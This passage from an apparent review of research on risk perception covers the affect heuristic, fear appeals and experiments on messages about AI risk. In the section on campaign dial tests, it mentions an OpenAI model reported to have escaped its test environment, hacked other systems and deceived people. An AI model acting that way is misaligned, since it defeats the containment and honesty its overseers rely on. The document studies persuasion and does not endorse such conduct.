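In the first study, 54 psychology students at the University of Western Australia rated the risks and benefits to society of 23 items, from bicycles to nuclear power plants. About half had roughly five seconds per rating, with an on-screen countdown and a beep at the end. The others had no time limit.

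For each item, the researchers calculated the correlation between the students' risk and benefit ratings, where −1 means perfectly opposed and 0 means unrelated. The average correlation was −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, it was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it, and for nuclear power plants, it was −0.30 and −0.07.

Haste strengthened the pattern, as one would expect if hurried people fall back on their feelings. If the pattern came from subtracting harms from benefits, which takes thought, haste should have weakened it. But the sample was small, and when the researchers calculated a correlation for each student, the difference between the groups (−0.45 for hurried students, −0.33 for the others) was only borderline significant, even by a lenient one-sided test.

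In the second study, just over 200 students at the University of Oregon rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short passage about each, and rated them again. Each student read only that the risks were high, that they were low, that the benefits were high, or that they were low. The low-risk passage on nuclear power described its safety record and the federal regulators at every plant. Students who read it lowered their average rating of nuclear power's risk from 7.48 to 6.61. They also raised their average rating of its benefit from 5.25 to 6.02, although the passage did not mention benefits.

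A student who reports benefits minus harms would also raise the benefit rating on learning that the harms were smaller than they had thought, so Finucane and colleagues were not quite right to argue that an analytical reader would have left it mostly unchanged. The time-pressure study is therefore better evidence against the rival explanation, although it is much the smaller of the two studies.

### The replication

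Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second study with the original passages. They registered their plans in advance and analyzed answers from 1,552 people in two samples, one from the United States and one from the United Kingdom. The average change in the rating that the passage did *not* address was as follows.

| What the passage said | Rating it did not address | Predicted change | Average change, in points out of ten |
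|---|---|---|---|
| Risk is high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risk is low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefit is high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefit is low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The fourth failed because people who read that a technology had few benefits lowered their rating of its benefits but did not raise their rating of its risks. In the original study, the only exceptions to the predicted pattern were also low-benefit passages, those on food preservatives and nuclear power.

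Efendic and colleagues offer two explanations. The low-benefit passages may have been too dull to change anyone's feelings. In the one on natural gas, for example, participants read that gas cannot replace electricity for lighting or refrigeration. They also suggest that people may have some sense of how the world works and know that useless technologies are rarely dangerous, since nobody would put up with a technology that was both.

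The main result in both papers is a correlation across twelve points, one for each combination of technology and passage. Each point compares the average change in the rating the passage addressed with the average change in the other rating. For the original study, Efendic and colleagues give a correlation of −0.74, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.92 to −0.30. The interval is wide because there are only twelve points. They found −0.87 in the American sample (−0.96 to −0.59) and −0.84 in the British one (−0.95 to −0.50).

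These strong correlations describe averages. Individual students were much less predictable, so a person's feelings about a technology clearly don't determine every answer. In the original study, the passage moved the rating it addressed in the intended direction only half the time. In those cases, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved in the opposite direction 23% of the time, and otherwise didn't change.

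Efendic and colleagues point out that the evidence that feelings caused these results is indirect. Neither team measured how people felt about the technologies before and after reading, so reasoning could have produced the same results. People may also simply take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

The American participants did report their general mood. The link between risk and benefit was stronger among those in a more pleasant mood, but few people in the sample felt bad, and an earlier experiment had found that a negative mood strengthened the link. More direct evidence comes from a 2006 experiment in which people who saw photographs of houses in flooded regions gave higher ratings of risk. But such photographs also remind people that floods happen, so even here the effect of feeling is hard to separate from the effect of information.

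### Feelings or remembered cases

People may judge a risk by how many cases they can recall, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Recalling deaths is also upsetting, so the effects of memory and feeling are hard to separate. To separate them, Efendić (2021), in *How do People Judge Risk?*, asked 143 Americans about eleven causes of death, including stomach cancer and car accidents. For each cause, a computer randomly decided whether to ask the participant to think of two or eight people in their social circle who had died of it, and whether to show a distressing picture. The participant then estimated how many Americans die of that cause each year.

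People who had been asked for eight cases gave higher estimates, with a median of 30,000 deaths against 25,000. The pictures had no significant effect on the estimates. Efendić concluded that memory may matter more than feeling, but the pictures barely changed how people felt. On a scale from 0 (unpleasant) to 100 (pleasant), people rated their feelings at 17.4 with a picture and 18.5 without one. Stomach cancer is already unpleasant to think about, so the pictures had little room to make anyone feel worse.

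The memory result is also odd, because in nearly two-thirds of cases people could not think of anyone who had died that way. Being asked for eight names may have suggested that such deaths are common. Efendić also found weak statistical evidence that remembering more cases made people feel worse, which in turn raised their estimates. Someone reading about AI would usually encounter both causes at once, since a list of alarming incidents provides examples and evokes dread.

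### Who shows the pattern

People tend to rate riskier activities as less beneficial, and this does not happen just because researchers ask for both ratings together. Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, surveyed about 600 Swedish adults on 64 activities. One group rated only the risks, another only the benefits, and a third rated both. The correlation between an activity's average risk and its average benefit was −0.85 when the same people rated both and −0.86 when different people did.

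The list of activities, however, included taking cocaine, smoking, shoplifting, drinking water and reading. In a follow-up with students, cocaine scored 6.2 out of 7 for risk and 1.6 for benefit, while water scored 1.7 and 6.0. Someone with perfect information and no feelings would also rate cocaine as riskier and less beneficial than water, so a negative correlation between risk and benefit on a list like this partly reflects real differences between the activities.

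The follow-up tested whether some people rely on feelings less than others. Its 41 students took several tests of ability, including the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have wrong answers that come quickly to mind. Students who did better on this test tended to have a weaker inverse relation between their risk and benefit ratings. The correlation was 0.44, and it fell to 0.32 after the researchers controlled for general intelligence. Skagerlund and colleagues advise caution because the sample was so small.

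A much larger Swedish survey points the other way. Sleboda and Lagerkvist (2021), in *The inverse relation between risks and benefits*, asked 3,228 people about pesticides, food additives, vaccines and two uses of gene technology. They also measured how much each person enjoys thinking hard. They expected the inverse relation to be strongest among those who enjoy it least, but found the opposite. On gene technology for plant breeding, the correlation between harm and benefit to humans was −0.51 among people who enjoy thinking and +0.36 among people who don't.

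Part of this may be an artifact. The people who don't enjoy thinking gave average ratings close to 7 out of 11 for nearly everything, including both the harms and the benefits of vaccines. Some may have ticked similar numbers all the way down the page, which alone would make harm and benefit appear to rise together. But the people who enjoy thinking clearly showed the inverse relation. This fits Kahan's nanotechnology experiment, in which feelings had more influence on better-informed people. Someone's intelligence or interest in a subject is therefore not a good reason to assume that feelings don't affect their view of its risks.

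### Feelings that ignore probability

According to the affect heuristic, people base their judgments of risk on their feelings. *Risk as Feelings* (Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues, 2001) focused more on cases where feelings and judgments disagree. Most theories of choice at the time were versions of what Kahan calls the "rational weigher" theory, in which feelings are a byproduct. These theories mainly considered *anticipated* emotions, such as the regret a person expects to feel after a bad bet. Loewenstein and colleagues drew attention to *anticipatory* emotions, such as the fear or dread a person feels while deciding.

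On their account, a person reacts to a risk in two ways. The considered estimate depends largely on the probabilities and the consequences. The emotional reaction also depends on things irrelevant to the estimate, such as the person's mood and how vivid or immediate the danger is. Each influences the other, but because they respond to different things they can conflict, and behavior then often follows the emotion. Many people are more frightened of plane crashes than of car accidents, though they know that car accidents are more likely. People with anxiety disorders typically know that there is little to fear in the situations they avoid. Carlsmith had the opposite experience with AI. He took the danger seriously before it felt real to him.

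Prospect theory, a leading account of how people choose between gambles, holds that they give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. A rise from 0% to 1% therefore feels much larger than a rise from 40% to 41%. In *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (2001), Rottenstreich and Hsee proposed that this distortion is greater for outcomes that arouse strong feelings than for other outcomes of the same monetary value.

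Their experiments supported the idea. According to the summary in *Ethical dilemmas are really important to potential adopters of autonomous vehicles*, people's ratings of strongly emotional outcomes barely changed as the probability rose from 1% to 99%. Other experimenters asked people how much money they would want to accept a risk of a painful but harmless electric shock, and people wanted about as much for a 1% chance of the shock as for a guaranteed one. Someone who weighed the shock by its probability would want roughly a hundred times more for the guaranteed one.

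The legal scholar Cass Sunstein named this tendency probability neglect. *Probability Neglect* (Sunstein, 2002) cites experiments on electric shocks and arsenic, along with public reactions to abandoned waste dumps, the pesticide Alar and anthrax. In one arsenic experiment, people read a vivid description of the cancer arsenic can cause and said how much they would pay to remove it from drinking water. The amount did not vary, even though the risk varied tenfold.

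Those results concern what people would pay or accept, and someone might dread a shock so much that even a small chance of it is hard to bear. More careful experiments allow for this. Makani et al. (2024) describe one in which Swiss students first said what they would pay to avoid a medicine's side effects, such as memory loss. The researchers then used each student's answers to construct matching choices, some emotional and some not. Studies of this kind have found that people choose less well when the outcomes are emotional.

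A listener who felt equally frightened by a 1% and a 20% chance of losing control of AI would be showing probability neglect. Hope is subject to it too, since Rottenstreich and Hsee reported the same insensitivity to probability for attractive outcomes as for unattractive ones. A 5% chance that AI will cure cancer may be about as thrilling as a 50% chance.

### Liking AI and fearing it

The affect heuristic also works in both directions. In the replication, people who read only about a technology's benefits lowered their ratings of its risks by 0.62 points. Similarly, a run of news about medical discoveries made with AI could make readers less worried that people will lose control of AI systems, though the discoveries have little bearing on that risk. A run of frightening news could also make them doubt the discoveries. The passages about high risk had a larger effect, 1.01 points, so alarming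 news may sway readers somewhat more. But neither team studied judgments about AI, and participants gave their ratings right after reading.

Surveys about AI ask about a single technology, so a correlation between its perceived risks and benefits compares one respondent with another. Suppose that respondents differ in two ways. They expect different levels of capability, *c*, and greater capability brings more of both risk and benefit. They also differ in how favorably they view AI, *v*, which raises their rating of the benefits and lowers their rating of the risks. In the simplest version, the risk rating *R*, the benefit rating *B* and the covariance between them, which always has the same sign as the correlation, are

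$$R = c - v, \qquad B = c + v, \qquad \operatorname{Cov}(R,B) = \operatorname{Var}(c) - \operatorname{Var}(v)$$

On these assumptions, a negative correlation means that respondents differ more in how favorably they view AI than in how capable they expect it to become. Those views may rest on more than feelings. A person who has studied the matter and concluded that regulators will keep AI under control has a good reason to expect both fewer disasters and more benefits, and might give the same ratings as a person who merely likes the chatbot on their phone.

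The correlation also doesn't show whether people are too worried or not worried enough, because it would stay the same if every respondent raised their risk rating by two points.

Comparing experts with the public doesn't settle the matter either. If AI researchers rated AI as safer and more useful than the public did, their knowledge might explain the difference, but so might the fact that people who like a technology are more likely to make a career of it. Sleboda and Lagerkvist call the evidence inconclusive on whether experts judge risks and benefits differently from other people.

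Feelings can also lead to correct judgments. Loewenstein and colleagues cite research by the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio and others on people with neurological damage that blocks their bodily reactions to risk but leaves their reasoning mostly intact. These people make markedly worse decisions about risk, which suggests that the reactions normally help. Most experiments on the affect heuristic have no correct answer to compare participants' judgments with, because they ask for ratings whose true value is unknown, such as the risk of food preservatives on a ten-point scale.

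Efendić's experiment on causes of death did have correct answers, and people were often far from them. The median estimate for homicides was 145,000 a year, against an official figure of 19,362. For heart attacks it was 10,000, against 111,777. Neither the pictures nor the request for more remembered cases made the estimates more or less accurate overall. Asking for more cases raised people's estimates, some of which had been too low. Someone who notices that good news about AI medicine has cut their estimate of catastrophe from 10% to 5% should therefore go back to the evidence on catastrophe, without assuming that 10% was closer to the truth.

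## Experiments with frightening and calm messages

Since the 1950s, communication researchers have run experiments on fear appeals, mostly to learn how to get people to stop smoking, drive safely or see a doctor. The affect heuristic concerns how feelings people already have influence their judgments, whereas a fear appeal tries to produce the feeling. These experiments are the largest body of evidence on whether frightening messages change minds.

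The main theory of how people respond to frightening messages is the *extended parallel process model*, which the communication researcher Kim Witte formulated in 1992. According to *Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news*, it goes back to a 1970 proposal by Howard Leventhal that people faced with a threat may try to control the danger or their fear. Ronald Rogers later identified four things that matter in a fear appeal: how severe the threat is, how susceptible the listener is to it, whether the recommended action works (*response efficacy*), and whether the listener is able to do it (*self-efficacy*).

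In Witte's model, people first judge the threat, and they ignore the message if the threat seems trivial or remote. If it seems serious, they consider whether they can do anything useful about it. People who think they can will deal with the danger, for example by looking for information or getting vaccinated, while people who think they can't will deal with the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, playing down the threat or rejecting the message. *Threat appeals reduce impulsive decision making associated with texting while driving* gives the example that a driver who feels able to stop texting will stop, while one who doesn't may decide that he can text safely.

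AI risk is an awkward case for this model because a smoker can quit, but a reader who learns that AI may cause human extinction can do very little about it alone. The model implies that some of these readers will protect themselves from the fear by deciding that the warning is hype. This idea could easily be used to dismiss every skeptic, but someone who has examined the argument and found a bad premise will also call it hype. The only way to tell these two kinds of reader apart is to ask for their reasons.

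### How much frightening messages change minds

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) is the largest pooled analysis of experiments testing the theory. It combines 248 separate samples from 127 papers, with 27,372 people in total. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one or none, and measured attitudes, intentions or behavior. The paper reports each difference as *d*, the gap between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation.

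| Comparison | Effect (*d*) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attitudes, intentions and behavior, all 248 samples | 0.29 | 0.22 to 0.35 |
| Messages with efficacy information | about 0.43 | 0.31 to 0.55 |
| Messages without efficacy information | about 0.21 | 0.13 to 0.29 |
| Most frightening against moderately frightening version, 21 samples | −0.05 | −0.34 to 0.24 |
| How afraid people said they felt, 71 samples | 1.00 | 0.83 to 1.18 |

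An effect of 0.29 is modest. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group ended up more in line with the message than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect on fear was more than three times as large in the 71 samples where researchers measured it, so a message can scare people a good deal without persuading them much. Making a moderately frightening message more frightening had no detectable benefit, although with 21 samples the interval is too wide to rule out a real effect in either direction.

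Efficacy information roughly doubled the effect, as one would expect from the model. But messages without it still worked, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals reliably backfired. Effects were also larger when the message asked for a single act, such as a vaccination, rather than a lasting change of habits, and when more of the audience were women.

The effects varied widely around these averages. In one experiment in the collection, by Wong and Cappella, the frightening message raised people's intentions by 0.81 when efficacy was high and had almost no effect (−0.01) when it was low. In a much smaller experiment on exercise, by Wurtele and Maddux, the effect was 1.42 with no efficacy information and −0.11 when the message assured people that they were capable of exercising. About 85% of the variation between samples was beyond what chance would explain.

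Peters, Ruiter and Kok came to a harsher conclusion in 2013. They accepted only experiments that varied threat and efficacy in all combinations and measured what people did. Only six qualified, and in those, threat and efficacy each changed behavior only when the other was high.

The disagreement is partly about which comparisons to trust. Tannenbaum and colleagues had far more data, but they mostly compared messages with and without efficacy information across different experiments, which also differed in topic, audience and other ways. Peters, Ruiter and Kok compared people within the same experiments, but they had only six studies, and one more could change the result. In *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (2022), Bigsby and Albarracín argued that earlier work had not properly estimated what each type of efficacy information contributes. In *A meta-analysis of fear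 appeals* (2000), Witte and Mike Allen found that strong fear combined with low efficacy produced the most defensive reactions, so people who reject a warning may still have been frightened by it.

Research on vaccines, most of it on COVID-19, has had less consistent results. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (Limbu and Huhmann, 2024) reviewed 54 studies, 38 of which measured whether people intended to get vaccinated. Of those 38, 18 found a significant increase and four found a negligible or negative effect. Counting significant results is a crude method, because small experiments often miss real effects. Still, the success rate was 87.5% in China and 33.3% in the United States, so an effect measured in one country may not predict the effect in another.

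### Frightening facts and frightening words

Most of these experiments don't isolate tone, because researchers usually make a message more frightening by adding more frightening content. Tannenbaum and colleagues illustrate this with messages about breast cancer. A severe version told women that many patients die, and a milder one said that early detection can lead to a cure. Readers have good reason to be more worried by the severe version, since it contains different information. To make the risk seem more personal, one version added "You also run that risk!" to the statistic that one woman in fourteen develops the disease. That addition is much closer to a pure change of tone, because women could have inferred it from the statistic. The frightening version in this experiment was higher in both severity and personal risk, so it is impossible to tell how much of its 0.24 effect on behavior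 came from the exclamation.

Many of the vaccine studies come closer to holding the content fixed. They compare a message about what people lose by refusing a vaccine with one about what they gain by accepting it. These can be two descriptions of the same fact, like a one in ten chance of disaster and a nine in ten chance of avoiding it. Their results were also mixed. Among Chinese college students, the message about losses was less effective at persuading them to get vaccinated against COVID-19. In another experiment it was more effective, but only among people who doubted that the vaccine worked, which is hard to reconcile with Witte's model.

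A 1974 experiment by Smart and Fejer is probably the most useful for judging whether persuasion tracks truth. They gave people frightening messages about drugs. For marijuana, the effect on people's intentions was close to zero (−0.05 among people who didn't use it and −0.17 among those who did). For a drug the researchers had made up, it was 1.66, one of the largest effects in the collection. The audience knew nothing about the made-up drug except what was in the warning. Most people are in a similar position when they first hear how a superintelligent system might escape human control. Their alarm would be about as strong whether or not such a system could exist.

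### Judging whether an argument is sound

A frightened listener might also become worse at spotting bad reasoning. A few experiments in Tannenbaum and colleagues' collection varied both how frightening a message was and how good its arguments were. De Hoog and colleagues found that fear was almost as persuasive with weak arguments (0.51) as with strong ones (0.65). Meijnders and colleagues found almost no difference in one paper (0.46 and 0.47), but in another, fear reduced agreement when the arguments were weak (−0.27) and increased it when they were strong (0.47). Each of these samples had between 32 and 54 people, which is too few to settle the question.

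Chen, Greschner and colleagues (2025), in *Emotionally Charged, Logically Blurred*, tested this more directly. They started with 200 short arguments from educational websites, each containing one of five common fallacies, such as circular reasoning or a hasty generalization. Large language models then rewrote each argument four times to add emotion while keeping its logic. One original argument was that ferrets must make wonderful pets because more and more people keep them. The rewrite added a sentence inviting the reader to imagine the joy of watching them dart around the room. Other rewrites inserted loaded words, so that being overweight "sadly" leads to a "heartbreakingly" shorter life.

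In a separate check of 200 rewrites, the researchers judged that the models had increased the emotional appeal in 94% and preserved the faulty reasoning in 89%. They then dropped the rewriting method that most often changed the reasoning.

Groups of three readers, all native English speakers with some higher education, labeled the 1,000 arguments with the fallacy they saw, if any, the emotion they felt, and how convincing the argument was. The researchers measured how accurately readers named the fallacies with an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when readers miss a type of fallacy or see it where it isn't. The score was 0.563 for the originals and about 0.48 for the emotional versions, a relative fall of 14.5%. The share of arguments in which readers saw any fallacy fell less, from about 91% to 86%.

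This is good evidence that emotional wording can obscure what is wrong with an argument. Some of the drop may come from the rewriting, since the models did not always preserve the logic. The collection also contained no sound arguments, so the experiment can't rule out that emotion made readers less critical in general. In that case, they might also have wrongly called fewer sound arguments flawed.

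Readers rated the emotional versions only slightly more convincing, by an average of 0.04 of a standard deviation, and 59% of all ratings were the lowest possible. Similarly, in an earlier study by two of the researchers, adding or removing emotion made no difference to how convincing an argument was in more than half of cases. In the remaining cases, emotion more often made the argument more convincing than less.

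The readers' own feelings were more strongly related to their performance. Those who reported fear scored 0.283 at naming fallacies, compared with 0.437 for those who reported no emotion and 0.528 for those who reported enjoyment. Chen and colleagues suggest that fear impairs reasoning. But nobody assigned readers to feel afraid, and poor reasoning could instead lead to fear, because a reader who misses the flaw in a frightening argument has more reason to be frightened by it. Readers also reported fear less often than any other emotion.

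### Judging whether a speaker is sincere

Emotion may also make listeners suspicious. In six experiments with nearly 6,400 people, the political scientist Talbot Andrews of Cornell University and two colleagues showed participants comments about climate change in mock news reports, text messages and TikTok posts. Neuroscience News' *Stoic Arguments Change More Minds Than Emotional Pleas* reports that people rated comments expressing fear or sadness as less authentic and less appropriate than more neutral ones. Even people who agreed with the speaker did this, and the pattern also held for posts by a climate skeptic. A sad face in a TikTok post made people more skeptical than text alone.

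The article's title overstates the results. Andrews said that the backlash was aimed at the speaker, and participants were no less worried about climate change after seeing someone get emotional about it. She distinguishes between making an audience emotional, which she considers a good way to get people to care, and displaying one's own emotions, which may not change anyone's mind. An activist who weeps may therefore have quite a different effect from one who calmly shows photographs of a flood, though people might call both emotional.

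These experiments varied emotional expression while keeping the issue the same, so they are closer to tests of tone than most fear-appeal studies. A comment that expresses fear still contains one extra piece of information, that the speaker is afraid. Participants seem to have discounted it because they suspected that the speaker was performing. Discounting it is right if the speaker is performing, but the researchers made the posts themselves, so there were no real speakers whose sincerity participants could judge. The results therefore don't show whether people are too suspicious of emotion or not suspicious enough.

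### Messages about AI

Researchers who test messages about AI have usually changed the content along with the tone. In a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, for example, a researcher who signs as Johanna in a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum randomly divided 1,200 Americans into four groups. Three groups each read an article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. The fear article covered only the risks, the hope article emphasized promising efforts to reduce them, and the mixed article moved from fear to hope. The fourth group was a control.

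The fear article raised people's ratings of existential risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hope article. Compared with the control group, it cut the share of people who rated the risk as extremely low by two thirds and raised the share who rated it as extremely high from 2% to 9%. Readers also found it less credible, which partly offset its effect. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, with no significant difference between them. Support was highest among readers of the hope article, apparently because they thought regulation would work and found the article more credible. The fear article increased support for a six-month pause in AI development the most.

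These results fit the fear-appeal research quite well, since efficacy again contributed to support for action. They are weaker evidence about tone, because reading about promising safety work also gives people information that may justify a lower estimate of the risk. Otto, a commenter from the campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, pointed out that with only one article per emotion, some other feature of the articles could explain the differences. Johanna acknowledges testing too many things without firm hypotheses, and advises caution.

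*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) varied the content of messages about AI rather than their tone. Its three studies included 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about existential risks, immediate harms such as bias, or benefits, except for a control group, which read none. ChatGPT had rewritten all the texts in the style of *The New York Times* so that any differences between groups would come from the content.

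The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. On a ten-point scale the effect was 0.31, which was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. The main question was whether the headlines would reduce concern about immediate harms, and they did not consistently do so. Catastrophic claims had some effect even when written in the style of a sober newspaper, but the experiment did not test whether an alarmed style would have strengthened or weakened this effect.

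The New York University study by Hou and colleagues, which compared human-like and plain wordings of the same articles, also tested articles with different content, warning of catastrophe. The researchers analyzed answers from 815 Americans who took surveys before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. Four groups each read the human-like or plain version of articles about either language models or recommendation systems. A fifth group of 97 people read the warnings of catastrophe, labeled the "Doomsday" packet in the study.

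The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under different hypotheses. For the Doomsday packet, the data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they had not, and about 37 times more likely if confidence in safety testing had changed. In both cases people became more negative, but the evidence on whether the packet changed their fears of losing control of AI was inconclusive. The human-like wording made little or no difference. When the researchers combined the two topics, the data favored no effect for 12 of the 13 outcomes.

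Hou and colleagues suggest that substance may matter more to readers than style, which is plausible, but the study did not vary emotional tone alone. It also had no control group for the Doomsday readers. The researchers compared those readers' later answers with their earlier ones. The questions about safety testing differed between the two surveys and came in the same order for everyone, so they could account for part of the change on that topic. The question about AI's effect on society was the same both times, so that result is more secure.

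*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, University of Augsburg, 2026) examines trust in AI as a source of information. In the first experiment, 862 people in Germany read a news article about a chatbot that had answered patients' questions better than doctors. Some versions stressed the technology's benefits and others its harms and uncertainties. Some versions also described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, and others as precise and objective.

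Silva Luna and colleagues report that the positive version raised trust by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale, but this figure applies only to articles that did not describe the chatbot as warm or precise. Adding the terms in their statistical model that let the effect vary with the chatbot's description gives an effect of about 0.03 for the warm chatbot and −0.05 for the precise one. So the positive slant made a difference only when readers had no other cue. Neither fear nor hope explained the result.

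In the second experiment, 868 people read a positive or negative article about AI and labor shortages, then talked to a chatbot about another subject. The article had no significant direct effect on how they rated the chatbot. But readers of the positive article were less afraid, and less fearful people trusted the chatbot slightly more, a small indirect effect of about 0.05 points on trust. The positive and negative articles stressed different facts, so the experiment again tested content and tone together. It also measured trust in a chatbot, and a person might trust a chatbot while still believing that more advanced systems could be catastrophic.

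Real audiences often hear a full argument from a committed speaker. On March 11, 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and a coauthor of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard University. He talked for about 13 minutes, discussed the arguments with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised objections, and took questions. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked the audience before and after the event for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if companies went largely unimpeded.

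Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median answer rose from the range centered on 50% to the one centered on 70%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and the rest did not change it. Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers.

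The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and their estimates were already far above the median of 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question in 2023. There was no control group, and the speaker was also an author of the study. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the talk, although the survey was anonymous. Soares's tone did not vary, so the event is evidence only of the combined effect of a talk, a discussion and a friendly audience. As with the invented drug, the people with the least other information, in this case the newcomers, changed their estimates the most. This is also what one would expect if the arguments were good and the newcomers hadn't heard them before.

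### Messages that campaigns choose for their effect

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who work for advocacy and campaign organizations, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilize the public, and recommend emphasizing harms to people's everyday lives, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships and mental health. One of their explanations is that people avoid thinking about death. Fear-appeal research gives this explanation little support, since Tannenbaum and colleagues tested three predictions about messages that mention death and none held. But extinction may be different because it is much harder to imagine than one's own illness.

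*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how the research firm Engagious wrote a script, tested it in July 2026, then rewrote it and tested it again in August. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show their reactions, and each round had separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The July script supported its warnings of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of an OpenAI model that had escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. This was much more persuasive, and many participants were horrified.

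The August script also replaced the claim that AI is making people dumber, for a similar reason. That claim had done poorly because participants who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. The new claim, that AI is "dehumanizing", scored much better.

Choosing a message for its effect can make it better or worse as evidence. A documented incident is a better reason to worry about AI systems escaping control than an executive's opinion, so in that case the more persuasive script was also better argued. The change to "dehumanizing" made the claim less clear. Researchers can test whether AI use impairs people's thinking, but it is hard to say what would count against the claim that AI dehumanizes them. In both cases the writers kept what moved the audience, and someone who heard only the final script couldn't tell which lines had replaced a weaker argument and which had replaced a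 clearer claim.

Engagious also tested an optimistic script that opposed the case for safety rules. Participants did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy, or its claim that AI would solve its own energy problem. Their disbelief doesn't refute those claims, any more than their horror at the OpenAI incident shows that a catastrophe is likely.

### Why changed beliefs are not more accurate beliefs

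All of the AI experiments measure a change in opinion without a correct answer to compare it with. The Harvard audience shows why this matters. Suppose that someone moves from 50% to 70%. If the true probability of catastrophe were 90%, the person's expected Brier score would improve from 0.25 to

$$0.9 \times (0.7-1)^2 + 0.1 \times (0.7-0)^2 = 0.13$$

If the true probability were 5%, the expected score would worsen from 0.25 to about 0.47. The survey results would be identical in both cases. A frightening message makes people more accurate if they underestimated the danger and it does not overshoot. A soothing message does the same for people who overestimated the danger. Researchers would need an independent estimate of the risk to know which group an audience belongs to, and the size of the risk is what is in dispute.

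Chen and colleagues knew which fallacy each argument contained, so their experiment measured how accurately readers judged the arguments. But a fallacious argument can have a true conclusion. For example, it is circular to argue that being overweight shortens life because it is unhealthy, but being severely overweight does shorten life. A reader who missed the fallacy would still have a true belief.

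Researchers could better test whether a frightening style makes people better informed by using questions with known answers. They could present the same statistics about causes of death in frightening, neutral and soothing styles, ask people to estimate related figures, and compare the estimates with the official numbers. Including both risks that people overestimate and risks that they underestimate would show whether the frightening style makes estimates more accurate or only raises every estimate. The experiment would not test whether speakers who sound alarmed are right more often than speakers who sound calm.

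## Experiments on motivated reasoning and the charge of interested belief

People who warn about AI and people who dismiss the warnings often accuse each other of believing what suits them. Psychologists have good evidence that this bias exists, but the best-known experiments show less than their reputation suggests.

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, gave the field its standard account of why wishes influence beliefs even though people can't simply believe whatever they like. In her view, someone who wants to reach a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memory for supporting facts and choose rules of evidence that favor the conclusion, but they accept it only if they find enough support. The process feels fair to them because they don't notice that they are recalling only part of what they know, or that they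 might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to.

In one experiment, Kunda and two colleagues led some students to think of introversion as desirable. Those students were quicker to recall times they had behaved like introverts and slower to recall times they had behaved like extraverts. But wanting a trait had only a limited effect on how people saw themselves. In a related experiment, extraverts who had heard that extraversion was an advantage rated themselves as more extraverted than extraverts who had heard the reverse, yet both groups rated themselves as far more extraverted than the introverts did.

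Wishes can influence a judgment more when the question is vague. Kunda cites research by David Dunning and two colleagues, who found that people are more likely to rate themselves above average on traits that are open to interpretation. The tendency shrank when the researchers gave people a specific definition. Hopes and fears can similarly influence an estimate of P(doom) that has no date and no definition of the catastrophe.

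People can also simply want to be right. In several of the experiments Kunda reviewed, people who expected to have to justify their judgments were less prone to common errors, but only if they knew this before they saw the information. But trying harder doesn't help someone who is using a bad method. In one case, people who expected to justify their predictions about a person were influenced more by irrelevant details.

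### Unwelcome test results

In 1992 the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez told people they were being tested for a dangerous enzyme deficiency. Decision Science News' *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions* reprints the psychologist Dan Gilbert's description of the experiment. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper and waited to see whether it turned green. For some, green meant they had the deficiency, and for others it meant they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed color. People who were hoping for green waited a lot longer before accepting the result.

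Ditto and Lopez also asked people to judge a student's intelligence from unfavorable information about him, which they read one card at a time until they had made up their minds. People who disliked the student stopped after a few cards, while people who liked him kept going in search of something good. People who stop looking as soon as they like the answer will end up with a biased collection of evidence, even if they judge each piece fairly. This applies equally to someone who reads about AI until they find a reassuring article and someone who reads until they find a frightening one.

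The test-strip experiment has an advantage over most others, because an unchanged strip was good news for one group and bad news for the other, depending only on what the experimenters had said. But the bad news was also more surprising. Most people who feel healthy reasonably assume that they don't have a rare deficiency, and anyone should double-check a test that contradicts a well-founded belief. Some of the extra waiting may therefore have been sensible.

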